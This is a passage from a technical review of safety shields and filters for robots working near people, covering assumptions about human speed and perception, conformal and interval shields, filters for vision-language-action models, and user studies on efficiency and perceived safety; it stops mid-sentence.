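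The improvement is real, but part of it comes from leaving difficult encounters out of the count. A car must still deal with a pedestrian who is already on the road. For these encounters, Hu suggests handing control to a human driver or switching to a more cautious filter that has its own certificate. A driver may have too little time to take over, so safety would depend heavily on the cautious filter. If it failed in a fifth of the rejected encounters, roughly the rate at which the learned worst-case policy failed against the adversary, these alone would cause failures in about 0.9% of all encounters, more than the 0.79% that the certificate allows for the rest.

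The certificate also applies only to the simulated opponent. Hu argues that less aggressive people should cause no more failures, and the earlier results for noisily rational people support this. But a stronger deceiver could cause many more. The opponent in the verification left the inferred range in only 2.4% of encounters, whereas the adversary free to break the inference hypothesis in the 2023 experiments made the filter fail in 36.4%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Hu started every encounter inside the learned safe set.

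Real people may differ from the simulated opponent in ways other than aggression. The statistical argument assumes that the filter's interventions do not change how the encounters unfold, and Hu acknowledges that the guarantee may fail if they do. People who shared a room with Lu and colleagues' robot often adjusted to its movements, which suggests that the assumption will often be wrong. So far, all the evidence for belief-space filters comes from simulation.

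## Whether people and sensors match what the shields assume

A safety proof applies to a person only if the underlying model covers their behaviour and the robot can locate them. Both conditions are easy to meet in simulation, because the designers write the person's behaviour and can give the robot the person's exact position. At a real workbench, the person may move faster than the model allows, or a shelf may hide their hand from the camera. How often this happens has to be measured, because it can't be determined from a proof.

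### How fast people move

The easiest assumption to test is the maximum speed at which people move, which the stopping shields set at 1.6 metres per second in some papers and 2 in others. Both figures come from ISO 13855, a standard for deciding how far from a machine to put a light curtain or similar device. The standard uses 1.6 metres per second for a person walking up to the machine and 2 for a hand reaching in over a short distance.

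People can exceed both speeds. Most adults walk at roughly 1.2 to 1.5 metres per second, so 1.6 covers an ordinary walk with little margin. Even a slow run of 10 kilometres per hour is 2.8 metres per second, and a hand can briefly exceed 2 metres per second in a throw or a punch.

A short burst of speed breaks the guarantee only if it takes the hand outside the predicted region before the arm stops. Schepp and colleagues' shield allowed for about 40 centimetres of hand movement during an average stop, so a hand that shot forward by 50 centimetres would leave that region. During the longest stop, it allowed for more than a metre, which is further than a hand travels in most reaches. An arm that brakes quickly can move more freely, but sudden hand movements are more likely to break the shield's assumptions.

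Researchers can check a limit like this with a *conformance test*, in which they record people, compute the predicted region for each moment and look for any movement that leaves it. The punches and attempted headbutt in Schepp and colleagues' demonstration were a small test of this kind, and no marker left the region. Pereira and Althoff's recordings of 38 people aged 18 to 49 provide a broader basis for limits on arm movement.

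Thirty-eight people are still a small sample, however many movements each of them makes. If the designers set the limit at the speed of the fastest person in the group, a random sample of 38 can show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one person in 13 is faster (by the 3/n rule). Showing that fewer than one in a thousand is faster would take about 3,000 people. Designers can add a margin above the fastest recorded speed, which probably helps a lot, but they cannot work out from the recordings how large the margin has to be.

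It may matter little that no volunteers were over 49, since a limit on human speed also covers anyone slower. Startled people are a bigger worry, because a volunteer who punches on request may not move like somebody who has just touched something sharp. Pereira and Althoff wanted their guarantee to cover such reactions.

Other assumptions about people are harder to test than a speed limit. A probability model requires the frequency of every movement in every situation, including the rare ones. The assumption that people will brake to avoid an accident apparently failed for some of the 18 people who drove against a shielded robot in a simulation. A speed limit requires only one number for each part of the body, and a single fast movement can refute it. This is a strong reason to prefer a speed limit wherever the robot can still do its job with the caution it requires.

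### How people adapt to a robot that always stops

Even a correct model of human behaviour can go out of date, because people act differently as they learn how a robot behaves. Somebody who has seen a robot arm stop for them many times has less reason to wait for it. They may reach across its path to save a second, or wave a hand at it to see what happens.

The live trials described earlier provide too little evidence to infer whether people come to exploit a cautious robot over weeks of working with it. Thumm and colleagues' user seemed to behave much the same beside a moving arm as people had beside a stationary one, while the people around Lu and colleagues' wheeled robot often adjusted to it.

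How much this matters depends on what the shield assumes. An assumed limit on how fast people can move still holds when they become careless, because carelessness does not make hands faster. The arm will stop more often, but still in time. A probability model, however, can fail badly. If people stepped in front of the robot in 1% of the recorded encounters, but do so in 5% once they trust it, the shield's calculated risks could be about five times too low.

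This problem is worst for shields that rely on people to brake. Suppose a driver has seen a robot give way at an intersection every day for a month. Today the driver is further away and has room to stop, so the shield lets the robot enter. But the driver expects the robot to give way as usual and keeps going. The driver may also have learned that edging forward makes the robot wait, which gives ordinary people a reason to make the kind of deceptive movements that belief-space filters have to handle.

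### When the camera may be wrong

These shields assume that the robot can locate the person accurately. Schepp and colleagues assumed a position error of at most 4 millimetres for a participant wearing motion-capture markers, but few workers will wear markers on the job. A robot that relies on a camera and a neural network can make a different kind of error, such as misclassifying a situation or failing to detect a hand.

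*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) adapts a shield designed for perfect perception to allow for such errors. Its example is an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway, simulated with a small wheeled robot. A neural network estimates the robot's distance from the line as one of five classes and its heading as one of three.

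Conformal prediction turns each estimate into a set of possible states. In the standard version, the designers run the network on images whose true state they know. They choose a cut-off that the true state's probability reaches in 95% of these images. For a new image, the set contains every state whose probability reaches the cut-off.

The shield then allows an action only if the original shield would allow it in every state in the set. If the robot could be on the line or slightly to the left of it, going straight may be acceptable in both cases. If it could be far to the left or far to the right, each steering action may be dangerous in one of the two cases, and the shield may have no action left to allow, in which case the robot is *stuck*.

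The guarantee covers one image at a time. The set contains the true state with at least 95% probability, as long as the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. If errors were independent, the probability that every set in a run of 30 images contained the true state could be as low as 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The images may also come from a different distribution, because the researchers placed the robot at random to take their pictures, while a shielded robot steers into some positions more often than others. Scarbro and colleagues leave guarantees for single actions and for whole runs to future work.

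They do prove a bound for robots with perfect perception. Suppose every allowed action has a risk of at most λ, assuming the safest choices afterwards, and the robot never gets stuck. The risk over n steps is then at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ at 0.1, the strictest value in the experiments, this bound reaches 96% after 30 steps. The actual risk may be much lower, but the proof does not establish that.

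For runs of up to 30 steps with imperfect perception, the conformal shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced these failures further, but made the robot very likely to get stuck.

### Intervals for the camera's errors

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) also use earlier observations. They assume an exact model of how the state changes after each action. They use labelled images to estimate how often the camera and its network produce each observation in each true state. These rates do not depend on how often the robot visits a state, so they stay valid when the shield changes the robot's route.

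Each rate is estimated from a finite number of images, so the method uses an interval for each. If a network missed a hand in none of 300 labelled images, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from 0 to about 1.2%. A model with 16 states and 16 observations has 256 such rates. If the designers want 95% confidence that all 256 intervals contain the true rates, the upper end of this interval rises to about 3%.

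Every observation then leads to a range of beliefs instead of a single one. Scarbro and Mangal work through a small numerical example, which could describe a shared tray. Before the observation, the probability that the tray is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the tray is clear, the camera reports "clear" with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. If there is a hand in it, the camera still reports "clear" with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. After such a report, the lowest probability that Bayes' rule allows is

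(0.4 · 0.7)/(0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. The shield uses the lowest. If the designers require a probability of at least 0.6 that the tray is clear, the arm has to stay out.

Let β be this required probability that an action is acceptable, and let γ be the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the robot safe. If the true error rates lie inside the intervals, the robot stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least

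(βγ)^H.

In the experiments, γ was 1. With β at 0.95, the guaranteed chance of avoiding failure was 36% over 20 steps of taxiing and 28% over 25 steps on a grid with obstacles. The robots actually avoided failure in 66% to 73% of the taxiing runs and 92% to 94% of the grid runs. But a guarantee for robots working near people would have to cover a much longer time. At five decisions per second, 20 steps take four seconds. For a guaranteed 99% chance of getting safely through an eight-hour shift at one decision per second, βγ would have to be within about one three-millionth of 1.

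Computing time is another limit. The version with the guarantee was practical for only two of the four benchmarks, taxiing and the grid with obstacles. It was too slow for balancing a pole on a cart and for a grid on which the robot can run out of fuel. A faster version that samples beliefs ran on all four, but without the guarantee.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their interval shield with the conformal one on taxiing, using the earlier paper's simulated camera data. At the settings with the fewest failures, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. An arm that is safe at a standstill loses only time when it gets stuck, so the conformal shield's results would be better for it if the arm still got enough work done. A walking robot, however, may fall if it gets stuck.

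On the original taxiing data, a belief-support shield of the kind Carr and colleagues proposed blocked almost every run from the first step. This kind of shield tracks which states are possible but ignores how likely each one is, and a noisy camera leaves too many states possible.

Neither team tested its shield with people. Both methods need a model of how the state changes, and if the state includes a person, the model must cover how that person behaves. The intervals also account only for the limited number of labelled images, not for differences between those images and what the sensor sees in use. If the labelled images show bare hands and the worker puts on dark gloves, the true miss rate may lie outside the interval.

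### Filters for robots that follow instructions

The taxiing robot had to distinguish only 15 safe states, but a general-purpose robot may have to work on any table, among objects that nobody listed in advance. *Vision-language-action (VLA) models* are learned policies that turn camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the banana" into movements for such robots. Robots controlled by these models often knock things over. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested a leading VLA model on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with obstacles near the objects or in the robot's path. Without a filter, the model avoided collisions in only 23.1% of episodes.

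Their filter, VLPSA, divides the workspace into small cubes and uses depth sensors to mark the occupied ones. It then computes a control barrier function h by solving Poisson's equation,

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f,

where f is negative throughout the free space and h is zero on the surface of every obstacle. The solution is positive wherever there is room to move. In one dimension, with obstacles at 0 and 1 metre and f set to −2, it is h = x(1 − x), which peaks halfway between them. If α is 2 per second, a point 10 centimetres from an obstacle may approach it at up to 0.225 metres per second.

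VLPSA applies this condition to several hundred points on the surface of the arm and of any object it holds. It raised collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2% over 1,600 episodes, compared with 73.0% for VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the gripper. The robot completed a similar share of episodes without a collision under the two filters (52.1% and 54.4%). However, the obstacle labels came from the simulator instead of a vision model, and the simulated depth measurements had no noise.

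VLPSA also ran on a real arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. In one continuous trial, the arm twice put a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and h stayed positive throughout. This shows that the system is fast enough to react to a person. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the computer calculates h from the occupied cubes that the sensors found. If the sensors had missed a finger, h could have stayed positive while the arm touched it.

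This system may also be more likely to miss a person than a box. To keep the arm from avoiding itself, the software discards sensor readings within a small margin of the arm's surface. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that this loses no information if no obstacle starts inside the margin and the robot keeps its distance. But a person can reach inside the margin, and their hand might then disappear from the map. The software also updates h from the map only 40 times per second, so a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 5 centimetres between updates.

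### Following hazards that move

VLPSA can avoid an obstacle without recognising what it is. Other filters save computing time by tracking particular objects, so they depend on choosing the right ones.

Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to name the hazard at the start of each episode. A detector locates the hazard, and the filter encloses it in an ellipsoid and follows it by tracking small patches of the image. The filter also covers the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm with five more ellipsoids and keeps these away from the hazard. Across six types of hazard movement, the share of episodes with collisions fell from 65.62% to 27.27%.

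The benchmark counts a collision when the hazard shifts by more than a millimetre, even if the arm did not touch it. The rate of episodes with recorded contact fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. In physical tests, a small arm touched the hazard, a bottle or a box, in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The simulated hazards moved at 5 centimetres per second, one fortieth of the speed that Schepp and colleagues assume for a hand, so the results provide little evidence about people.

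In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate did not change noticeably, but in those episodes the filter would not protect a person standing next to the unguarded hazard.

The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the object that the robot is about to handle and treats all other tracked objects as obstacles, so it doesn't need to name the hazard. It identifies the object using one of the vision-language-action (VLA) model's attention heads, parts of the network that weight different regions of the image. If the result is unclear, the filter treats every object as an obstacle.

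When obstacles moved, this filter had collision rates of 14% to 34% across the four groups of tasks. A filter that used only the obstacle's starting position had rates of 50% to 90.5%, on average hardly better than no filter, even though the simulator gave it that position exactly. Current information about a moving obstacle can therefore be more useful than an accurate first measurement.

Park and colleagues protect only the gripper, and their software looks for movable objects at the start of an episode and tracks those. It would not track a hand that reaches in later unless somebody extended the method.

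### Naming the danger in words

Forbidding all contact is sometimes too strict, since a robot may be allowed to push a book aside but not a glass of wine. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one filter to enforce instructions such as "avoid the milk box". The filter learns the value function of the worst-case game from camera images and text instead of computing it from known positions.

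The filter still allowed many collisions. In 50 scenes where the robot had to place a block, it reduced the collision rate from 76% to 46%. When the robot had to wipe a table, the rate fell only from 84% to 72%. A version that received the exact positions of all objects had collision rates of 46% for placing and 48% for wiping, so perception errors seem to explain much of the problem in wiping but not in placing. Even the version with exact positions had learned the safety rule imperfectly.

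The filter responded to the words. In scenes with two objects, the robot hit the forbidden one in 26% of episodes when placing a block, and touched the permitted one in 74% when the nominal controller steered towards it. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, it hit the forbidden one in 52% of episodes.

Training such a filter requires examples labelled as safe or unsafe, and vision-language models can miss many violations if they are used to label them. Tabbara and colleagues showed eleven such models 250 images with a violation and 250 without. The model with the highest overall accuracy recognised 95.2% of the safe images but only 56.4% of the violations. Several others called almost every image safe. For a safety filter, missing a violation is more dangerous than flagging a safe image.

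The table gives the collision rates from these simulations. They are not directly comparable, because the tasks and the definitions of a collision differ.

| Filter | Situation | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLPSA, by Wilkinson and colleagues | Obstacles at rest | 76.9% | 8.8% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Six hazard conditions | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Park and colleagues | Moving obstacles | 76% | 27% |
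| Tabbara and colleagues | Placing a block | 76% | 46% |
| Tabbara and colleagues | Wiping a table | 84% | 72% |

### An exact filter on an estimated scene

It may seem puzzling that filters built on control barrier functions, which come with a proof, allow any collisions. The proof concerns the scene in the computer. Let d be the true distance between the arm and a hand, and let d̂ be the robot's estimate. The filter keeps d̂ at or above some clearance c. If the estimate is never wrong by more than e, then

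d ≥ c − e.

With a clearance of 20 centimetres and an error of at most e = 5 centimetres, the arm stays at least 15 centimetres from the hand. Designers can therefore restore the full guarantee by adding e to the clearance, as the stopping shields do with their sensor error δ.

This works only if e is a true maximum. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, the estimated position of a moving hazard was typically off by about 5 centimetres, but the largest error could be larger than that. If the robot fails to detect the hand, the filter has no d̂ to keep above c, so no margin helps. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on a perception system that never underestimates the space an obstacle takes up.

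The gaps extend beyond perception. Agarwal and Raghunathan list the conditions under which the barrier proof would hold, among them a hazard that stays still, exact knowledge of the scene and a controller that adjusts continuously. The real filter acts in steps, and its equations do not include the hazard's velocity. If no movement satisfies all the filter's conditions, it carries out the policy's original action, which leaves the robot unprotected. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop instead, which is the better choice for an arm.

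Agarwal and Raghunathan also measured how much the estimates reduced protection, using episodes in which the hazard moved 30 centimetres and then stopped. Collisions occurred in 46.0% of episodes without a filter and in 18.4% with the filter and perfect knowledge of the hazard's shape and motion. Using a detector for the shape raised the rate to 20.2%, and tracking the motion from images raised it to 22.4%. Better cameras would therefore have prevented only a small part of the remaining collisions. Most of them probably came from the other gaps in the proof, such as the unguarded elbow and upper arm.

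### The case for partial protection

There is still a reasonable case for building these filters. Tabbara and colleagues argue that VLA models may not learn to be careful if their training examples contain no risky situations, and that the models can ignore safety instructions unlike those they were trained on. Safety requirements also differ between users and places, so a separate filter that people can adjust is useful even if the policy improves. Agarwal and Raghunathan describe the reduction in collisions as an empirical result rather than a guarantee, and regard the filter as a practical layer of protection that can run on a laptop processor.

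For glasses and bottles, this seems right. A robot that knocks over fewer than half as many things is better, even without a proof. The argument is weaker for people, partly because they adapt. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter divided the collision rate by about 2.4. If people trusted the filter and came within the arm's reach 2.4 times as often, there would be as many collisions as before. A rate of 27%, or even 9%, is also far above the one injury in a million encounters that a factory operator might want.

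Designers can combine the two kinds of protection, because a stopping shield accepts any nominal controller, including a VLA model with a filter around it. The filter could protect the objects on the table, while a separate sensor tracks people and the stopping shield keeps the arm from hitting them. The guarantee for people would then depend on that sensor and the speed limit, not on whether a vision-language model named the hazard correctly. The hardest part might be finding a sensor that rarely loses sight of people in a home full of furniture.

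### What evidence would settle the question

Conformance tests would have to include many more people, and a more varied group, than the 38 whom Pereira and Althoff recorded. Tests for a factory would need new agency workers as well as experienced staff, in gloves and work clothes, doing their jobs beside a moving arm. Tests for a home would also need children. Testers should record some of the same people again after weeks with the robot, and compare how close they come and how suddenly they reach. If a shield relies on people to brake, the tests must also measure how often they fail to, including when distracted.

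Testers should measure how often the robot's sensors miss a person for long enough that the robot could hit them, because error rates for single images can be misleading. If a network misses a hand in 1% of images and the errors are independent, it will almost never miss the same hand ten times in a row. But if the misses are all due to one type of glove, it may fail all day to detect the hands of a worker who wears those gloves. Testers should therefore report results separately for different clothing, lighting and postures.

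The robot may also be more likely to lose track of people when they move dangerously. For example, a hand that reaches behind the arm is both harder to see and more likely to be in the way. Suppose the robot loses track of a hand in one encounter in 1,000, and a hand gets into the arm's path in one in 1,000. If the two were independent, they would coincide once in a million encounters. If a hand the robot has lost track of is ten times as likely as usual to be in the arm's path, they coincide once in 100,000.

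This is why trials with blocked views are important. Wilkinson and colleagues name blocked views as a limit of their perception system, and Schepp and colleagues left them for future work. Testers could move a dummy hand with realistic skin and sleeves out from behind boxes, shelves and the arm itself, at speeds up to the assumed limit, and check whether the arm stops before contact. An independent motion-capture system would have to record the hand's true position, so that the result does not depend on the sensors under test. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 such trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the arm fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters of that kind.

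## What shields cost in speed, task success and comfort

A shield also has to leave the robot useful and reasonably pleasant to work beside, or a factory may switch the shield off or put the robot back behind a fence. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) cites a survey of German system integrators, the companies that install robots in factories, in which 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots. These are opinions, so they do not show how much work a robot loses or whether the people beside it mind when it stops. An experiment with a jigsaw puzzle examined both.

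### A jigsaw puzzle beside a moving arm

Pereira, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, recruited 28 people aged 22 to 30 with little or no experience of robots. Each had to assemble a children's puzzle at a table outside the robot's workspace, fetching the pieces one at a time from the base of the robot arm. Meanwhile, the arm moved in and out at up to 0.43 metres per second and switched at random between three positions.

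For 15 participants, the Munich stopping shield protected them from the arm. For the other 13, the arm stopped whenever a marker on their body entered a fixed zone. The researchers drew a box around the arm's workspace and extended it by the distance a person could cover before the arm stopped:

2.0 m/s · 0.186 s ≈ 0.37 metres.

The 0.186 seconds is the arm's longest stopping time, 0.174 seconds, plus 0.012 seconds of delays. The shield used the same speed limit, delays and braking, so both groups had the guarantee that the arm would be at rest before any contact. The groups differed in how early the arm slowed or stopped.

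Each person did the puzzle four times a day on three separate days. The table gives medians per trial. Idle time is the time the arm lost by slowing down or stopping.

| | Shield | Static zone |
|---|---|---|
| Arm idle, first day | 37.1 s | 59.5 s |
| Arm idle, last day | 35.1 s | 55.5 s |
| Arm idle, all trials | 36.2 s | 56.6 s |
| Person's time, first day | 146.6 s | 148.1 s |
| Person's time, last day | 124.2 s | 117.0 s |
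| Person's time, all trials | 137.4 s | 128.5 s |

Over all trials, the shield cut idle time by 36%. Judging by the medians, the arm was idle for about 26% of each trial with the shield and 44% with the static zone, so it did roughly a third more work per minute with the shield. One participant in the shield group said that when the arm moved to one side, they tried to take pieces from the other. Working around the arm in this way only helps if it can keep moving while somebody is in its workspace.

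The median time people needed for the puzzle was nine seconds longer with the shield. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the study had too few participants to rule out that people worked a little more slowly beside the moving arm. A slowdown would matter wherever a worker's time costs more than the robot's. The puzzle did not depend on the arm's movements, so nobody had to wait for the arm. At a workbench where the arm hands over parts, every stop could delay the person too.

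### Feeling safe and being safe

Physical safety depends on whether the robot can injure someone, while perceived safety is how safe that person feels. Pereira and colleagues compared perceived safety in two groups, one working with a static zone and the other with the shield. After the first and last of twelve trials, they asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "I felt safe when working with the robot". Perceived safety rose in both groups, although the physical protection had stayed the same. The groups did not differ significantly after the first trial, but after the last, the static-zone group felt safer than the shield group.

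This difference had a p-value of 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce one at least as large about 1% of the time. The researchers ran nine such tests on the questionnaires, and a strict correction for nine tests would require a p-value below 0.006, so the result is suggestive and needs replication. The study provides even less evidence about comfort, because participants' answers to the comfort questions were too inconsistent to combine into one score.

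This may be because the static zone stopped the arm earlier and further away. People may also need longer to get used to an arm that keeps moving. Six of the 15 people in the shield group said they needed more time, compared with one of the 13 in the other group. Only one person in each group found it annoying when the robot waited for them, so the idle time that a shield saves seems to matter more to whoever pays for the robot than to the person beside it.

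Designers could give up some of the saving to make the arm less threatening. Pereira and colleagues point out that gentler braking would make the arm slow down earlier and more smoothly. But if the longest stop took twice as long, the shield would have to allow for another 0.35 metres of human movement.

People can feel unsafe near a robot that cannot hurt them. *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026) compared encounters with a real automated guided vehicle (a driverless vehicle that carries loads around a factory) to the same encounters in virtual reality. Three of the ten participants felt less safe in virtual reality, though they knew that the virtual vehicle could not hurt them. Participants said their discomfort came mainly from the vehicle's sideways distance and the moment it began to swerve. A shield that lets a robot arm work 0.2 metres from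 somebody, as Thumm and colleagues describe, may therefore keep people physically safe and still frighten them.

The opposite mistake, treating a good questionnaire score as evidence that a robot cannot injure anyone, is more dangerous. In the puzzle experiment, people felt safer as they got used to the robot, but they might also have done so beside a robot without a shield.

### How the arm gets out of the way

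Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, had 111 people aged 18 to 68 rate four ways the same robot arm avoided them. The arm either sped up or slowed down as it moved away, and it kept either a short or a long distance. Its controller plans only movements that end in a full stop before any collision. But it uses a neural network to predict where the hand will go instead of covering every position the hand could reach, so its guarantee is weaker than a stopping shield's.

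None of the four styles made the interaction noticeably more demanding. People rated the arm as more hesitant when it slowed down (about 2.5 on a four-point scale) than when it sped up (2.2). They also rated the slowing arm as weaker, more fragile and rougher. Lopez and colleagues used ten scales, and only the differences in hesitancy and strength would remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests. Distance had no significant effect on any of the scales.

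This could be a disadvantage for shields that can only brake along the planned path, because they always respond to a person by slowing down. But Lopez and colleagues did not measure how safe people felt, and some people may prefer a hesitant robot. An arm that speeds up near somebody also needs more room to stop. It seems too early to redesign shields based on these ratings.

Shields may cause fewer delays if robots tell people what they need. In *Collaborative Conversation in Safe Multimodal Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a robot communicated with people to prevent the slowdowns and stops that occur when they come too close. The average task took 150 seconds, compared with 196 with standard communication, and the robot's idle time fell from 70 seconds to 35. Both versions complied with the same safety standards, and participants reported less stress with the new form of communication.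 Some of the idle time that people blame on a shield may therefore be due to poor communication.

People can misunderstand why a robot changes speed. In the puzzle experiment, one participant wrongly thought the arm sped up after a delay to make up for lost time, and another wrongly thought it gradually adapted to them. Pereira and colleagues suggest using lights or a display to show when the arm is slowing down because of the person.

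### Learning a robot's limits by touch

People can also learn how a robot behaves by handling it. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) studied professional dancers who improvised with robot arms over five workshops. One dancer guided an arm by hand while a second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. The paper argues that people learn safety somatically (through the body), by touch and movement, as well as through rules and briefings.

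The arms froze abruptly whenever a dancer pushed them past the manufacturer's limits, such as those on speed or torque. The dancers wiggled the arm to feel for the limit, as they might with a human partner, but they could not reliably sense it before the arm locked, so they had to move more slowly. Benford and colleagues propose *soft boundaries*, where the arm resists increasingly as it approaches a limit, so that people can feel the limit coming. Control barrier functions already slow an arm gradually, so designers may be able to build this warning into a shield.

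Two months later, the dancers knew the arms well enough to turn their backs to them. During one improvisation, an arm lightly touched a dancer's back, and the dancer ducked away. The colleague holding the emergency stop was alarmed but did not press it, because she trusted the dancer's judgement. In another case, the team replayed the wrong recording, and the arm moved towards the legs of a dancer who was leaning back on cushions. This time the colleague pressed the emergency stop. The soft furniture was there for safety, but it may have made it harder for the dancer to get away.

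The second incident also shows that bodily skill is less useful when someone is resting and does not expect the robot to come near. Benford and colleagues want such skills to add to other protection, not replace it. They did not count injuries or compare the dancers with people who had only received a briefing. Dancers are also unusually good at managing physical contact, and the arms had no verified shield. The study gives good reason to let people handle a robot during training, but workers who learn by feel when an arm will stop may misjudge it after a software update changes its braking.

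### When an override confuses the controller

A sudden intervention can also disrupt a controller that learned from human demonstrations. Suppose that in every demonstration the sponge moves straight to a basket. If a filter steers the gripper around a box, the robot ends up in a position that no demonstration covered. The controller may then fail to get the sponge to the basket, even though the filter prevented a collision.

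*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a real arm with two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. The researchers first gave each model 200 ordinary demonstrations per task. They then replaced 150 of these with demonstrations either of varied paths with no obstacle in the way or of several ways around an obstacle. The table shows the share of 20 runs in which the arm completed the task.

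| Model and task | Ordinary data, no filter | Ordinary data, filter | Varied paths, filter | Avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run, even when it completed the task. With the filter, it had no collisions in these 240 runs. The paper's headline improvement in safe task completion, from 0% to 90%, compares the best results with the unfiltered arm. Compared with the filter alone, which is a more informative baseline, the best results rose from 5% or 40% to 90%. The effect was not uniform, and the filter slightly increased GR00T's success with the sponge.

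Huang and colleagues explain the improvement by comparing how often the robot is in each state. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, p_ν the distribution in the new ones, and p_S the distribution when the robot runs with the filter. The distance D between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If a share β of the training data is new, then

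D((1 − β)p₀ + βp_ν, p_S) ≤ (1 − β)·D(p₀, p_S) + β·D(p_ν, p_S).

If the new demonstrations are closer than the old ones to what the robot will encounter, adding them brings the training data closer to it. Suppose the gripper is on the direct path 90% of the time in the ordinary demonstrations but only 40% of the time with the filter. The distance is |0.9 − 0.4| + |0.1 − 0.6| = 1. If three quarters of the data come from new demonstrations in which the gripper is on the direct path 30% of the time, the combined figure is 45% and the distance falls to 0.1. However, nobody knows p_S before the filter has run, and a smaller distance does not guarantee that the robot will complete its task.

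Keeping the robot on its intended path can also limit the loss in task success. Römer and colleagues compared filters in three simulated tasks while a ball moved across the table. The unprotected arm completed 91% of its runs on average. Success fell to 4% with a control barrier function that pushed the arm off its path, and to 69% with their own shield, which only brakes. Allowing low-energy contact raised the shield's success rate to 72%. The paper also reports 70% for another unprotected version, apparently the path-following controller with its safety checks switched off. If so, most of the loss came from the way this controller plans movements, and the safety stops barely reduced success.

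Braking works well if the obstacle moves out of the way, as a ball or a person usually does. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the obstacle stayed on the direct path, so an arm that could only brake would have waited indefinitely.

### Training behind a shield, and taking it away

For controllers that learn by trial and error, training behind a shield probably helps most when collisions would otherwise end an attempt early, as they did in Thumm and Althoff's simulation. It probably slows learning when the shield blocks harmless actions, because the algorithm cannot test whether they are useful.

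Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, looked for ways to make a shield intervene less often. A simulated arm had to reach targets near a person whose movements were replayed from a recording. The ordinary shield triggered a failsafe stop in 2.5% of the arm's decisions, and in up to 7.5% at the start of training.

Their method checks each whole decision before the arm moves, whereas the shield checks one short step at a time. If completing the movement and then stopping could lead to a collision, the method picks a different action. One version tries random alternatives until one passes the check, and the other looks for a safe target close to the original. The shield keeps running, so a bad substitute can waste time but cannot make the arm unsafe. Both versions reduced failsafe stops to about 0.25% of decisions, or from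 about ten to one in an attempt with 400 decisions. The random version did not reduce performance, and the other reduced it only slightly.

If the robot loses points whenever the shield intervenes, the size of the penalty is hard to get right. In a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the shield intervened. A penalty of 0.1 made the robot avoid the shield above all else, and its performance fell sharply. For the arm, the researchers also tried an algorithm that adjusts the penalty automatically, but it never learned to do the task well with few interventions.

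One advantage of a penalty for interventions is that it encourages the algorithm to choose safe actions by itself, which matters if somebody later removes the shield. Suppose the shield turns "continue" into "wait" whenever a person is in the way. Without a penalty, both choices earn the same reward, so the algorithm does not learn to prefer waiting, and the robot may drive into the person once the shield is gone. Crediting the reward to the substitute action does not solve this, because the algorithm learns the value of waiting but not what continuing would have caused.

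A model that has learned careful habits still needs a shield. Huang and colleagues tested two π0.5 models with the filter switched off. The model trained on varied demonstrations avoided collisions in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. The model trained on obstacle-avoiding demonstrations did so in 65% and 35% of runs. With the filter on, neither model had collided in the same conditions.

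### Comparisons still missing

None of these studies compared different kinds of shield using the same people, task and robot. Pereira and colleagues compared one shield with a static zone, using separate groups of people. Lopez and colleagues used the same participants throughout but varied the settings of a single controller. Römer and colleagues compared several filters in simulation, with a ball instead of a person. Permitting contact lets an arm get much further along its path, but nobody asked the people beside it whether they would accept being bumped so that it could work faster. SHARP's 16% improvement came from simulated driving, so it provides no evidence about comfort either.

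Using the same participants would make small differences much easier to detect. The puzzle times varied with a standard deviation σ of roughly 24 seconds. Suppose the true difference d between two kinds of protection is nine seconds. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need

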